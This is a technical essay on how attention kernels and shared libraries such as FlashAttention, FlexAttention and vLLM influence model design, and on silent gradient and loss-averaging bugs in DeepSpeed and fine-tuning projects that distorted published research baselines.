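Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all N tokens, so S contains N² scores. A text of 32,768 tokens gives about 1.07 billion scores per head, which take up 2 GiB in a 16-bit format. The 32 heads of one layer need 64 GiB, while NVIDIA's A100 chip has 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory in total. Because this memory grows with the square of the text's length, a text of 8,192 tokens, a quarter as long, needs a sixteenth as much. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 134 megabytes per head and 4.3 gigabytes for 32 heads at that length.

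Moving all these numbers also takes time. A standard program writes S to the chip's main memory, reads it back to compute P, writes P and reads that back to multiply it by V. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, pointed out that the A100's main memory transfers at most 2 terabytes per second, against an estimated 19 for the small memories next to its processors. But each of those small memories holds only 192 kilobytes. FlashAttention therefore works in pieces that fit:

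1. It divides the queries, keys and values into blocks.
2. It loads one block of queries and one block of keys and values, and computes only the scores between them.
3. For each query it keeps the highest score so far, m, and two running totals: ℓ, the sum of exp(score − m), and a, the sum of exp(score − m) × value.
4. If the next block contains a higher score, it multiplies both totals by exp(old m − new m) and then adds the new block's terms.
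5. After the last block it divides a by ℓ and writes the result to main memory.

Suppose a query has scores 1 and 3 in one block and 5 and 2 in the next, with matching values 10, 20, 30 and 40. After the first block, m is 3, ℓ is exp(−2) + 1 = 1.135, and a is 21.35. The second block raises m to 5, which multiplies both ℓ and a by exp(−2), or 0.135. Adding the new terms gives ℓ = 1.203 and a = 34.88, so the output is 34.88/1.203 = 28.99. Ordinary softmax over all four scores gives the same answer. *FlashAttention-2* (2023), which describes a faster successor, also presents the method as exact.

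The full score matrix never reaches main memory. For the 32,768-token text, m and ℓ together take 256 KiB per head in FP32, while the scores would take 2 GiB. Training needs the attention weights again in the backward pass, and FlashAttention recomputes them using the saved m and ℓ. This adds arithmetic but saves time. In a test by Dao and colleagues with GPT-2 medium, arithmetic rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion operations, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

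### The cost of a variant without a kernel

In an ordinary PyTorch program, a researcher can test a new idea about attention by adding a line that changes the scores, S, before the softmax. This isn't possible with FlashAttention, because the scores exist only briefly inside the kernel. The researcher has to rewrite the kernel, including its backward pass, or return to the slow method. At 32,768 tokens, the slow method needs 64 GiB for the scores of one layer, and another 64 GiB if the program also keeps the softmax output, P, so the experiment may not run.

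*Flex Attention* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2024) listed the attention variants that existing kernels could handle. In the table, "stored mask" means that PyTorch's built-in function can handle the variant only by reading an extra N × N matrix from memory.

| Variant | Change to attention | FlashAttention-2 | FlashAttention-3, 2024 version | PyTorch's built-in function with cuDNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
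| Sliding window | Only nearby tokens count | Yes | Yes | Stored mask |
| ALiBi | Distant tokens get lower scores | Yes | No | Stored mask |
| Soft-capping | Keeps scores within a fixed range | Yes | No | No |
| PrefixLM | Tokens in an opening passage can also attend to later ones in it | No | No | Stored mask |
| Neighbourhood attention | Each pixel of an image attends to those around it | No | No | No |

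For attention variants without native support, PyTorch's built-in kernels took 5.5 to 8 times as long as a specialised kernel. Whole training runs slow down less than that, because attention is only part of each step. Combining variants can also be slow, even when a kernel supports each one. FlashAttention's kernel for generating text supported both ALiBi and grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, but nobody had tuned it for the combination, which ran at about a fifth of the possible speed.

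ALiBi is the clearest case of a developer dropping a design because shared software didn't support it. ALiBi subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the tokens. MosaicML, which Databricks later bought, used it in MPT-7B, and Databricks credits it for the model's ability to handle texts of 65,000 tokens. But the early FlashAttention kernel could not apply this penalty. Hugging Face's *feat(server): Add Non flash MPT*, a note on a change to the company's inference engine, gives this as the reason for serving MPT without FlashAttention.

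MosaicML eventually switched to rotary embeddings, which encode position by rotating the queries and keys before the kernel receives them, so a standard kernel works unchanged. PyTorch's *FlexAttention* reports that the company gave the lack of kernel support as its main reason. This account is second-hand, and the PyTorch team was promoting its own solution to the problem, but the Hugging Face note independently confirms that the kernel was missing.

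### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gave this kind of outcome its name. An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Hooker's main example is the deep neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to multiplying large matrices. Deep networks became widely accepted only after researchers began to train them on graphics chips (GPUs) in the 2000s. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs.

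Hooker's argument also covers software. LISP and Prolog, the dominant languages of AI research until the mid-1990s, suited logical rules but were clumsy for neural networks. Most neural-network researchers worked in lower-level languages such as C++. She also cites a 2019 paper by Barham and Isard on capsule networks, an unusual design for recognising images. Capsule networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, whose makers had optimised them for matrix multiplication.

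The history shows that unsuitable tools can hold back a good idea for decades. It is less helpful for judging a design that labs are neglecting today. Deep networks are a persuasive example because they eventually succeeded, whereas capsule networks may have been held back by their tools or may not be very good. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

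She suggested specialized programming languages and programs that tune themselves to the hardware as remedies. Both are now common in attention kernels.

### FlexAttention and cheaper kernels

PyTorch's developers designed FlexAttention so that researchers could try a new kind of attention without writing a kernel. They call the earlier reliance on handwritten kernels a "software lottery" and argue that such kernels can never cover every case, because researchers also want to combine variants, and five optional features allow 32 combinations.

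A FlexAttention user writes a short Python function that receives one score and the positions of the two tokens, and returns a new score. For ALiBi the function is a single line:

new score = score + slope × (key position − query position)

With causal attention, the key never comes after the query, so the added term is zero or negative. PyTorch's compiler translates the function into Triton code, inserts it into a handwritten FlashAttention-style kernel and derives the backward pass. A separate function can specify which pairs of tokens to ignore. FlexAttention divides the score matrix into blocks, usually 128 by 128, and skips any block with nothing to compute. With causal attention, this saves about half the work.

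In tests by Dong and colleagues, FlexAttention ran at 0.68 to 1.43 times the speed of FlashAttention-2 on attention variants that FlashAttention-2 already supported. In a complete training program, replacing PyTorch's built-in attention function with FlexAttention made training up to 2.4 times as fast. That program packed several documents into each sequence, and the built-in function had to read an N × N mask to keep them separate.

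FlexAttention has since become popular, but it remains slower than FlashAttention-3. PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4*, from March 2026, reports that over a thousand public repositories use FlexAttention. It also reports that FlexAttention had gone from about 80% of FlashAttention-3's speed to about 60%, as both improved at different rates. The difference was even larger on Blackwell, NVIDIA's newer generation of chips. Researchers would find a design that worked, then find it too slow in FlexAttention and need a specialist to rewrite it at a lower level.

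FlexAttention can now insert a user's function into FlashAttention-4, which makes it 1.2 to 3.2 times as fast as the older Triton version on work limited by arithmetic. Among other gaps, this route cannot yet train a bias whose values the model learns, so users who need one must use the Triton version. Attention variants are now easy to try, but running one at full speed in a large model can still require expert work.

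FlexAttention is also limited to designs that modify attention scores or skip some of them. *Flashlight* (2025) describes a PyTorch compiler extension that generates fast kernels from ordinary attention code, including some designs that FlexAttention cannot express. Its developers evaluated it only for inference.

Labs with their own kernel programmers depend less on what shared software already supports. DeepSeek used TileLang to prototype attention variants quickly while it was still deciding on the design of DeepSeek-V4, and it chose a design for which no public kernel existed. With a context of a million tokens, the Pro version needs 27% of the arithmetic per new token and 10% of the cache that DeepSeek-V3.2 needed.

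Speed still influences what DeepSeek wants to build. *DeepSeek-V4* proposes replacing SwiGLU, a common function inside the expert sub-networks, with one that avoids exponentials and division, because those operations can delay the matrix multiplications around them. DeepSeek openly gives speed as its reason, although the obstacle is partly the chip and not just the software.

### Support on release day

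An open-weight model has few users until popular software can run it. If its design matches an existing one, an inference engine may need little more than a new configuration. MiniMax's M2 used full attention, in which every token can attend to all earlier ones, but its successor, M3, uses sparse attention. In the forum thread *Minimax m3 support*, a user asking vLLM's developers about M3 noted that M2 had worked with the existing FlashAttention kernels, while M3 would need new ones.

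M3 uses a small extra calculation to score blocks of 128 earlier tokens, then runs ordinary attention on the most relevant ones. vLLM added a separate attention component for M3, with several new kernels for prefill and decode. MiniMax supplied part of the code for NVIDIA's newest chips. The key-value cache could keep its usual form because M3 selects whole blocks and vLLM already stores the cache in blocks. Users only have to set the block size to 128.

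Models that mix attention with other kinds of layer were harder to support. Mamba and linear attention layers replace the growing key-value cache with a fixed-size state. PyTorch's *Hybrid Models as First-Class Citizens in vLLM* (2025) illustrates the difference with NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 12B v2. A block of 16 tokens takes about 64 KiB in an attention layer, while a Mamba state takes 2.57 MiB for the whole conversation. At 128,000 tokens, the attention cache is nearly 200 times larger than the Mamba state.

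vLLM's old engine, V0, stored Mamba states separately, and users had to guess how many conversations to reserve space for. Too high a guess could exhaust the memory, and too low a guess reduced the number of users served at once. The new engine, V1, could at first mix full attention only with sliding-window attention, as in Gemma 3 and gpt-oss, because it required memory blocks of equal size. Its developers solved this by enlarging the attention blocks, to 672 tokens in one case, and padding the Mamba states slightly to match.

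The developers also had to fix a bug in which writing a Mamba state could corrupt another block of the attention cache. In tests with 32,000-token prompts, V1 produced 2% to 18% more output than V0 with Nemotron Nano 12B v2, and up to 91% more with IBM's Granite 4.0 H Tiny.

Recent designs from well-known developers have waited very little for basic support:

| Design | When it became public | Support in vLLM |
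|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 layers | Paper in 2024 | Workaround in V0; full support in V1 by November 2025 |
| Qwen3-Next, with linear attention in most layers | September 2025 | 11 September 2025, in a development build |
| MiniMax M3, with sparse attention | Weights on 11 June 2026 | Announced on 12 June 2026 |
| Kimi K3, with Kimi Delta Attention | Weights on 27 July 2026 | The same day |

The release date of M3's weights comes from Modular's *Day Zero* (2026), and the date of vLLM's announcement comes from vLLM's list of posts. vLLM (2025) announced support for Qwen3-Next. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the engine's developers previewed their work on K3 a week before the weights came out, so they had evidently seen the design in advance. A university group with an equally unusual model could hardly expect the developers to prepare for it in the same way.

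Basic support can also leave out useful features. Prefix caching, which reuses the stored results for a repeated opening passage, was still experimental for Mamba-2 hybrids in November 2025. According to vLLM, decode context parallelism, which divides the cache of a long conversation among chips, gained support for hybrid attention only with version 0.26.0 in July 2026. That was ten months after Qwen3-Next was released. Support can also end, as it did when version 0.10.0 removed the code for Phi-3-small and its block-sparse attention.

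Transformers can lengthen the wait for vLLM support or shorten it. According to the release notes for vLLM 0.9.0, users of Falcon-H1, another hybrid, needed to install an unreleased development version of Transformers. But vLLM can also run a model through the Transformers code without its own implementation of that model. It added Google's VaultGemma this way in version 0.27.0, in the summer of 2026, although Google had released the model the previous September. VaultGemma's design is not unusual, so the long wait probably reflects low demand.

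### Vocabularies and other reusable parts

Many developers start from a vocabulary that another lab has published, even though tokenizer libraries such as SentencePiece can build a new one from any collection of text. MosaicML used EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX tokenizer for MPT-7B. Meta combined about 100,000 tokens from OpenAI's tiktoken with 28,000 of its own, mainly for languages other than English, to make Llama 3's 128,000-token vocabulary. Alibaba extended OpenAI's cl100k vocabulary, which GPT-4 uses, to about 152,000 tokens for Qwen.

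Byte-pair encoding, the common way to build a vocabulary, starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair. Frequent words in the source text become single tokens, while words in languages that are rare in that text remain in many pieces. A developer who reuses another lab's vocabulary also adopts that lab's mix of languages. Text in a poorly covered language then needs more tokens, so it takes more computation to process and fills the context sooner, which explains Meta's additions. GPT-J, an open model from EleutherAI, even inherited tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary that came from Reddit usernames.

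A tokenizer's splitting rules are a separate choice from its vocabulary. Before merging, the tokenizer cuts the text at certain places, and no token can cross a cut. OpenAI's rule for cl100k groups up to three digits together, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. Llama 3 keeps this rule. Alibaba borrowed OpenAI's vocabulary for Qwen but chose to split every number into single digits.

Building a vocabulary takes little computing power compared with training a model, so developers probably reuse tokenizers mainly for other reasons. A published tokenizer already works with common tools, and a familiar one makes models easier to compare. Reuse also helps with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens for a large one to check, because this normally works best when both models have the same vocabulary. Changing the vocabulary after training has begun takes a lot of computing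 power, because the model has learned separate weights for each token. People who later fine-tune the model usually keep its vocabulary.

Model code is also reusable, and its structure makes some changes easier than others. Zhou, presenting Apple's AXLearn, counted how many existing lines developers would have to change to add rotary embeddings or a mixture of experts across all their model variants. Rotary embeddings required 400 in Megatron-LM and 320 in DeepSpeed. A mixture of experts required only 20 in Megatron-LM but 4,000 in DeepSpeed, where every component that contains the changed part also needs a new version. Apple reports zero for AXLearn in both cases. Although these are Apple's estimates for a comparison with its own product, and exclude the code of the new part itself, they show that the work needed to add the same design can vary widely between libraries.

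### Software or merit

Labs might all choose the same design because it works best, not because shared software favors it. An experiment could separate the two explanations by comparing a common design with a neglected one in three ways: after the same amount of training data, after the same number of hours with existing kernels, and after the same number of hours with equally well-tuned kernels. If the neglected design does better on equal data and with tuned kernels but worse with existing ones, the existing software is what puts it at a disadvantage. If it does worse on equal data, it is probably a worse design, unless it needs so much less compute to run that it can make up the difference.

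Such a test would have to be large. Sun explains in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that MiniMax's earlier mix of linear and full attention matched full attention on the usual benchmarks. Its weakness in multi-step reasoning became clear only at a larger scale.

The timing of adoption offers evidence that is easier to gather. If a missing kernel is the main obstacle, use of a design should rise soon after the kernel appears. FlashAttention-2 supported ALiBi by the end of 2024, yet developers of large models have mostly stayed with rotary embeddings. Rotary embeddings may be better, or labs may have seen no reason to return to ALiBi after building up code and experience with rotary embeddings. Causation can also run the other way, because programmers tend to write kernels for designs that already look promising. For instance, vLLM's developers rebuilt its memory management for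 hybrid models after MiniMax released the hybrid model MiniMax-Text-01 in January 2025.

Hooker's evidence is historical, and Dong and colleagues timed kernels without tracing how researchers responded to the delays. Neither measured how many design decisions software has changed. Labs' accounts of their own decisions are more direct evidence, but labs rarely attribute a decision to a single cause.

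MiniMax had several reasons for using full attention in M2. Sun puts most weight on quality and on the difficulty of detecting subtle weaknesses before a model is very large. He adds that the software for linear and sparse attention was much less mature. Linear attention should start to need less compute than full attention at a few thousand tokens, but in practice it was more sensitive to rounding, and MiniMax still had to make it work with prefix caching and speculative decoding. LMSYS called M2's return to full attention a pragmatic choice and said that evaluation, data and infrastructure all had to mature.

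Sun thought the software problems were solvable, and MiniMax released M3 about eight months later. M3's sparse attention still applies softmax to ordinary keys and values, so it avoids several of the difficulties he had listed for linear attention. MiniMax may have chosen sparse attention for its quality, its fit with existing software, or both.

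## Training bugs that many projects inherit without noticing

Shared software can also change models in ways that nobody intended. A silent error is a fault that changes a program's results without stopping the program or triggering an error message. In training, the loss still falls and the run still produces a working model, but not the one that the developer's data and settings should have produced. If the fault is in a popular library, many groups may train worse models for months without noticing.

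Public evidence about these bugs comes mostly from open-source bug reports and from academic groups that fine-tune open-weight models. Closed labs have disclosed very few of their own.

### Crashes, settings, chips and rounding

A crash is easier to deal with than a silent error because the run stops and usually leaves an error message that points to part of the code. A bad setting can do as much damage as a silent error, but the software is doing what the developer asked. If the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, is too low, the developer can solve the problem by raising the rate.

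A defective chip can also produce wrong numbers without any warning. Running the same calculation on a healthy chip then gives a different answer, whereas a logic mistake in the program gives the same wrong answer on both. Rounding differences are usually harmless and shrink when the developer switches to a more precise format such as FP32, but a logic mistake remains.

*Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu et al., 2025) describes two faults of this kind. Colossal-AI, a distributed-training library from HPC-AI Tech, kept loading the same prompts instead of new ones. DeepSpeed updated the learning rate only after the optimizer had changed the weights, so the optimizer still used a default value.

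### What bug studies have counted

The clearest figures on how often bugs give wrong results come from *The Foundation Cracks* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which examined 313 bug fixes made to Transformers and vLLM in 2024.

| Effect of the bug | Transformers | vLLM | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 130 | 39 | 169 |
| Wrong result | 84 | 36 | 120 |
| Slow or wasteful of memory | 9 | 6 | 15 |
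| Program hangs | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Other | 5 | 1 | 6 |

54% of the bugs caused crashes and 38% gave wrong results. For example, one of the vLLM bugs could produce incorrect text when the maximum length of a conversation was not a multiple of the cache's block size. More than half of the crashes came from code that called another component incorrectly or no longer matched it after an update. The most common cause of wrong results was an incorrectly programmed algorithm.

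The true share of silent errors is probably higher than 38%, because they are more likely than crashes to go unnoticed and uncounted.

Yu and colleagues studied 308 resolved bugs in distributed-training libraries: 168 in DeepSpeed, 131 in Colossal-AI and 9 in Megatron-LM. Wrong results were among the three most common effects, along with crashes and failures to compile. The study included only closed reports that the project had labelled as bugs and linked to a fix. Projects differ in how carefully they do this, so the low count for Megatron-LM does not show that it has fewer bugs.

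About 48% of the fixes changed ten lines of code or fewer. Small mistakes in these libraries can reach many users, especially through DeepSpeed. Yu and colleagues found 375 public projects with more than 100 GitHub stars that list DeepSpeed as a dependency, 22 of which had more than 10,000 stars. Using the same 100-star cutoff, they found 15 projects that depend on Colossal-AI and 10 that depend on Megatron-LM. The study could not cover closed training systems, whose bugs may be different.

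*A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of the same three libraries, classified 849 issues that users had reported. It left out problems that developers solved by changing the library itself, so it mainly covers users' difficulties with installation, incompatible versions and settings. Managing versions and dependencies solved 37% of the cases. For problems that appeared during training and evaluation, the most common cause was a wrong setting in the system or its tools. The study is good evidence that the libraries are hard to use, but it provides little evidence of how many faults users inherit.

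### Why tests missed the bugs

Transformers had about 6,900 working tests when Jiang and colleagues examined it, but only 14 of the 230 Transformers bugs (6%) made a test fail when they were introduced. This figure understates how well the tests work, because developers usually correct a change that fails a test before the project accepts it. Many of the bugs that tests catch therefore never need a later fix and don't appear in such a sample.

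To find out why the other bugs had escaped, Jiang and colleagues ran the tests on 139 of the Transformers bugs:

- For 32%, no test ever ran the function that contained the bug.
- For 42%, a test ran the function but not under the conditions that triggered the bug. The tests for one image-and-text model, Idefics2, always switched its cache off, so they could not detect a bug that appeared only with the cache on.
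- For 26%, a test ran the faulty lines but did not check the result closely enough to notice that it was wrong.

Many tests compare the output with an answer that a developer wrote in advance. About a fifth of vLLM's tests instead compare two implementations that should agree, often vLLM and Transformers. If vLLM and Transformers have the same mistake, a test that compares them still passes.

Distributed training also makes testing expensive. Yu and colleagues describe a DeepSpeed error that appeared only when a user trained a large model on eight A100 chips with 1,024 gigabytes of system memory. Another user could not reproduce it on a smaller machine. Projects can't test every combination of settings at that scale after every code change.

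### How DeepSpeed discarded micro-batches

The best-documented silent error in a training library came from an attempt to fix gradient accumulation in DeepSpeed. DeepSpeed can keep the optimizer in CPU memory, which is cheaper and more plentiful than GPU memory. This option, called CPU offloading, appeals to groups with few GPUs because Adam's two running averages alone take 56 gigabytes in FP32 for a model with 7 billion weights.

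With offloading, the GPU computes the gradient for each micro-batch, and the CPU updates the weights once it has the total. DeepSpeed counts the micro-batches as they are processed. According to DeepSpeed's *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*, the counter ran 1, 2, 3, 4 in the first training step but 0, 1, 2, 3 in all later ones, and the code also copied gradients at the wrong times. In September 2024 the project accepted a change that made the numbering consistent and rewrote the conditions for copying.

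The rewritten code had a new bug, which Limozin, Durech and colleagues traced and fixed in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026). The code copied gradients to the CPU only when the counter was 0, which was true only for the first micro-batch. The GPU kept adding up the later gradients correctly but never sent them to the CPU, so the optimizer updated the weights using the first micro-batch alone.

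Suppose four micro-batches give gradients of 0.4, −0.2, 0.6 and 0.0 for one weight. The correct average is 0.2. The software divides each gradient by four before adding it, so the contributions are 0.1, −0.05, 0.15 and 0. With the fault, the optimizer receives only the first, 0.1. If the second micro-batch had come first, the optimizer would have received −0.05 and moved the weight in the wrong direction.

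Adam partly compensates for gradients that are always too small, because it scales each weight update according to the size of past gradients. The bigger problem is that three-quarters of the data in this example never affects the weights, even though the developer paid to process all of it. Training still works to some extent, much as it would with a smaller batch.

The fault appears only with a particular combination of settings:

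- The optimizer is in CPU memory.
- The run uses stage 1 or 2 of ZeRO. Stage 1 divides the optimizer's data among the chips, and stage 2 also divides the gradients.
- Each training step has more than one micro-batch.

The same version of DeepSpeed computed correct gradients when the optimizer stayed on the GPU. Three popular fine-tuning projects, OpenRLHF, Llama-Factory and Hugging Face's TRL, could pass the fault on to their users. They hadn't copied any faulty code, but they let users train with DeepSpeed, so anyone who installed an affected version and chose the settings that triggered the fault got incorrect gradients.

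DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm* acknowledges that a comment on the September 2024 change had already pointed out the problem. Another warning sign was the gradient norm, a measure of the gradient's overall size that training software usually displays, which was much too low. But a developer who sees only one curve can't tell what its normal level should be.

Limozin and colleagues compared their results with two other setups, DeepSpeed with the optimizer on the GPU and verl, a reinforcement-learning library that uses PyTorch's FSDP instead of DeepSpeed. After they moved the copying instruction out of the branch, the loss and gradient norm matched both. DeepSpeed accepted the fix around April 2026, about 19 months after the bug entered the code.

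### Averaging the averages

A second bug is in the loss calculation. The software averages the loss within each micro-batch and then averages those results, when it should divide the total loss by the number of counted tokens in the whole batch.

Suppose one micro-batch has 100 tokens with a loss of 2.0 each, and another has 900 tokens with a loss of 1.0 each. The true average loss per token is (200 + 900)/1,000 = 1.1, but averaging the two micro-batch averages gives (2.0 + 1.0)/2 = 1.5. Each token in the short micro-batch then has nine times as much influence as a token in the long one, so the model learns too much from short answers and too little from long ones.

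The same mistake happens if each chip averages over its own tokens before the software averages across chips, so a project can make it without using gradient accumulation.

According to Limozin and colleagues, the mistake came from code for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of general text. It does no harm there because developers pack documents together so that every chip has the same number of tokens, which makes the average of the chips' average losses correct. Fine-tuning uses questions and answers of different lengths, and usually only the answer's tokens count towards the loss. The chips then have different numbers of counted tokens, so the same code gives the wrong loss at almost every step.

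The repair uses a total that covers all chips. If chip k has a summed loss of Sₖ, there are N counted tokens on all chips together, and D is the number of chips, then chip k should use

Lₖ = D × Sₖ/N

The factor D cancels the division by D that occurs when the software later averages the gradients over the D chips. If each chip holds one of the two groups of tokens from the example, the losses are 2 × 200/1,000 = 0.4 and 2 × 900/1,000 = 1.8. Their average is 1.1, the correct value.

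The problem became widely known in October 2024, when Daniel Han and Michael Han of Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, described it in a blog post. Hugging Face published an article about fixing it in the same month. Other projects took much longer:

| Project | State of the loss-averaging fault in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| verl | Fixed in November 2025 |
| OpenRLHF | Not yet fixed; Limozin and colleagues had submitted a repair |
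| Llama-Factory | Not yet fixed |

The bug that discarded micro-batches was in DeepSpeed, so one repair there fixed it for every project that upgraded. The averaging mistake is in each project's own code, so each project has to correct it separately. Some evidently did not, even after the mistake was publicly explained. Jiang and colleagues say that errors in gradient accumulation have harmed "countless models", but there is no count of the affected models, and the harm depends on how much the answers in a dataset differ in length.

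### What the two faults cost

Limozin and colleagues measured the damage by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on about 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. They trained each version three times with different random seeds and averaged the scores on five mathematics benchmarks and one general-knowledge benchmark.

| Training software | Average score | Standard deviation |
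|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both faults | 48.3 | 0.8 |
| Loss averaging fixed | 49.1 | 0.9 |
| Optimizer fixed | 53.4 | 0.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| verl | 53.8 | 0.1 |

Fixing the optimizer alone raised the average by 5.1 points, far more than the variation between runs. Fixing the loss averaging added 0.8 points on its own and 0.6 on top of the optimizer fix, but three runs each are too few to measure such small gains precisely. The training curves show more clearly that both faults mattered. The optimizer fault shifted the general level of the loss, and the averaging fault made it jump around from step to step. With both fixes, OpenRLHF's curve matched verl's.

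The agreement with verl is important because its developers wrote their training code separately. A fix can raise a score without being correct, but two separately written programs are unlikely to reach the same loss, gradient norm and final score if one still has a major bug.

A final score cannot show whether a software fault or a bad setting is to blame. Limozin and colleagues ran verl, which had neither fault, with poor settings from another paper, including a learning rate ten times lower. The average score was 48.3, the same as for OpenRLHF with both faults.

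### Research papers with weakened baselines

The settings came from one of several papers proposing mixed-policy methods, a new way to train models to reason. The standard method has two stages: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, and then reinforcement learning. Mixed-policy methods combine the two in a single stage, and their inventors reported better results than with the standard method.

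The optimizer fault affected only the baselines in these comparisons, the ordinary fine-tuned models that the new methods had to beat. The new methods used verl, which does not use DeepSpeed, but some of the baselines used software that does. The fault lowered those baselines' scores, which made the new methods look better than they were. If both sides had used DeepSpeed with the same settings, the fault would probably have lowered both scores and distorted the comparison less. The averaging fault was less one-sided, since early versions of verl had it too.

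Limozin and colleagues compared five of these methods with the corrected standard method. The table's average covers six mathematics benchmarks, so it is not comparable with the scores above. The scores for the new methods are those their inventors reported, except for ReLIFT, which Limozin and colleagues retrained.

| Method | Average | Problem with its original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, corrected | 52.2 | |
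| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, corrected | 57.0 | |
| SRFT | 53.2 | Learning rate ten times lower than in other papers |
| HPT | 52.7 | Settings not described |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | Baseline scores taken from LUFFY |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | OpenRLHF with DeepSpeed |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | Llama-Factory, with unpublished settings |

The standard method beat its best rival by 3.8 points. Even the corrected fine-tuned model, without any reinforcement learning, scored higher than three of the five rivals. Prefix-RFT reused LUFFY's baseline scores, including the error in them, which shows that a fault can spread without any code.

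LUFFY, ReLIFT and SRFT had all appeared at leading conferences, but the reviewers did not catch the weak baselines. Reviewers rarely train a baseline themselves, and a score a few points too low looks plausible.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the standard method reached 43.7, while the best mixed-policy method reached 21.5. Llama had seen much less mathematics in pretraining than Qwen, so it rarely solved a problem before imitation had taught it how, and reinforcement learning had few correct answers to strengthen. Prompt differences may also explain part of the gap, because three of the five rival scores, including the 21.5, came from papers that used a simpler prompt. Earlier researchers had chosen that prompt because they thought Llama could not follow the longer one. After correct fine-tuning, Llama followed the longer prompt without difficulty, so the faulty training may have caused the apparent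 weakness.

The new methods also did not deliver the claimed savings in computing power. With 50 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 500, the standard method scored 55.6 on the Qwen model and needed about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, compared with 6.7 × 10¹⁹ for LUFFY and 8.8 × 10¹⁹ for ReLIFT.

The published comparisons are therefore unreliable, but the methods may still be useful. SRFT scored 62.5 on benchmarks outside mathematics, against 59.9 for the standard method. Adding a mixed stage after proper fine-tuning might also help, but none of the papers had tried it. Limozin and colleagues could not confirm that the faults had affected the baselines for ReLIFT and HPT, and assumed it from the software or earlier work that those two papers had followed. They name seven more methods whose baselines should be checked.

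Some independent evidence supports the conclusion that the two-stage method works better. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) also found that fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning beat combined training. They attributed this to extensive fine-tuning providing a better starting point, and doubted that methods tested on only about 46,000 examples would hold up with more data.

### More gradient faults in DeepSpeed

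DeepSpeed had a different fault in the optimizer it uses for some BF16 models, which the developers fixed soon after the offloading fault. It appeared with ZeRO stage 1 when users chose to add up gradients in FP32 to reduce rounding errors. According to DeepSpeed's *Fix BF16_Optimizer last-microbatch grad leak under ZeRO-1*, the software averaged the gradients across chips before it had added those from the last micro-batch. Each chip then added the gradients from its own last micro-batch, which the other chips never received, and updated its share of the weights.

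With W chips and G micro-batches per step, the share of the data that fails to influence a given weight is

(W − 1)/W × 1/G

If 16 chips each process eight micro-batches of four texts, the full batch contains 512 texts. The chips' last micro-batches contain 64 texts in total, but only four of those affect any given weight, which leaves out 60 texts, or about 12% of the batch. The four have 16 times the influence they should, because the software has not averaged them with the other 60.

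A user noticed the problem because the loss changed with the size of the micro-batches, even when the total batch size didn't. To confirm it, the user trained a model with 64 million weights on two chips for ten steps, once with 16 micro-batches per chip and once with four larger ones. The final losses were 6.896 and 6.999, a gap of 0.103. Without DeepSpeed the gap was 0.0002, which is ordinary rounding, and the fix reduced DeepSpeed's gap to the same level. The test proves the fault was real, but ten steps with such a small model can't show how much it would harm a long training run.

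The fault was present from at least version 0.18.6 to version 0.18.10. Version 0.18.9 also contained the offloading fault that Limozin and colleagues had found, but the two faults occurred under different settings.

DeepSpeed's developers also repaired two related faults:

- With CPU offloading, a program could run several backward passes before an update while the setting for gradient accumulation stayed at 1. DeepSpeed then kept only the last gradient. DeepSpeed's *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step* added tests for this case and for the earlier loss of micro-batches.
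- With BF16 and ZeRO switched off, DeepSpeed divided the gradients by 65,536. As DeepSpeed's *Fix bf16 gradient norm divergence with ZeRO stage 0* explains, the software was reversing the multiplication of the loss that FP16 training uses, although it had never multiplied the loss. It also failed to clear old gradients between steps.

All of these faults involve a feature that works on its own but fails in combination with another. They may have been found close together because people had begun to examine this part of the code more carefully, in which case the number of repairs is partly good news. Some tools automatically check a training run for such faults.

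### Evidence about flagship models

The experiments by Limozin and colleagues show damage to research comparisons and to fine-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion weights, but not to a closed lab's flagship model. A large lab is also less likely to need CPU offloading, which mainly helps developers who are short of GPU memory. The averaging mistake is a more plausible risk, because a lab could make it in private fine-tuning code without using any of the affected projects.

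The closest known case from a closed lab is the PyTorch summation bug that OpenAI found while training GPT-4.5. According to remarks reproduced by Glenn's Digital Garden, it caused a crash once every hundred or thousand steps, which the team could easily have dismissed. Weights & Biases reports that it also silently produced incorrect results. OpenAI's engineers had voted on the likely cause of their problems, and one of them, quoted by Deciphr AI, said the right answer received the fewest votes. They fixed the bug, and none of these accounts reports that it harmed the finished model. The XLA fault that affected some of Claude's answers to users in 2025 also involved a closed lab, but it occurred in serving rather than training.

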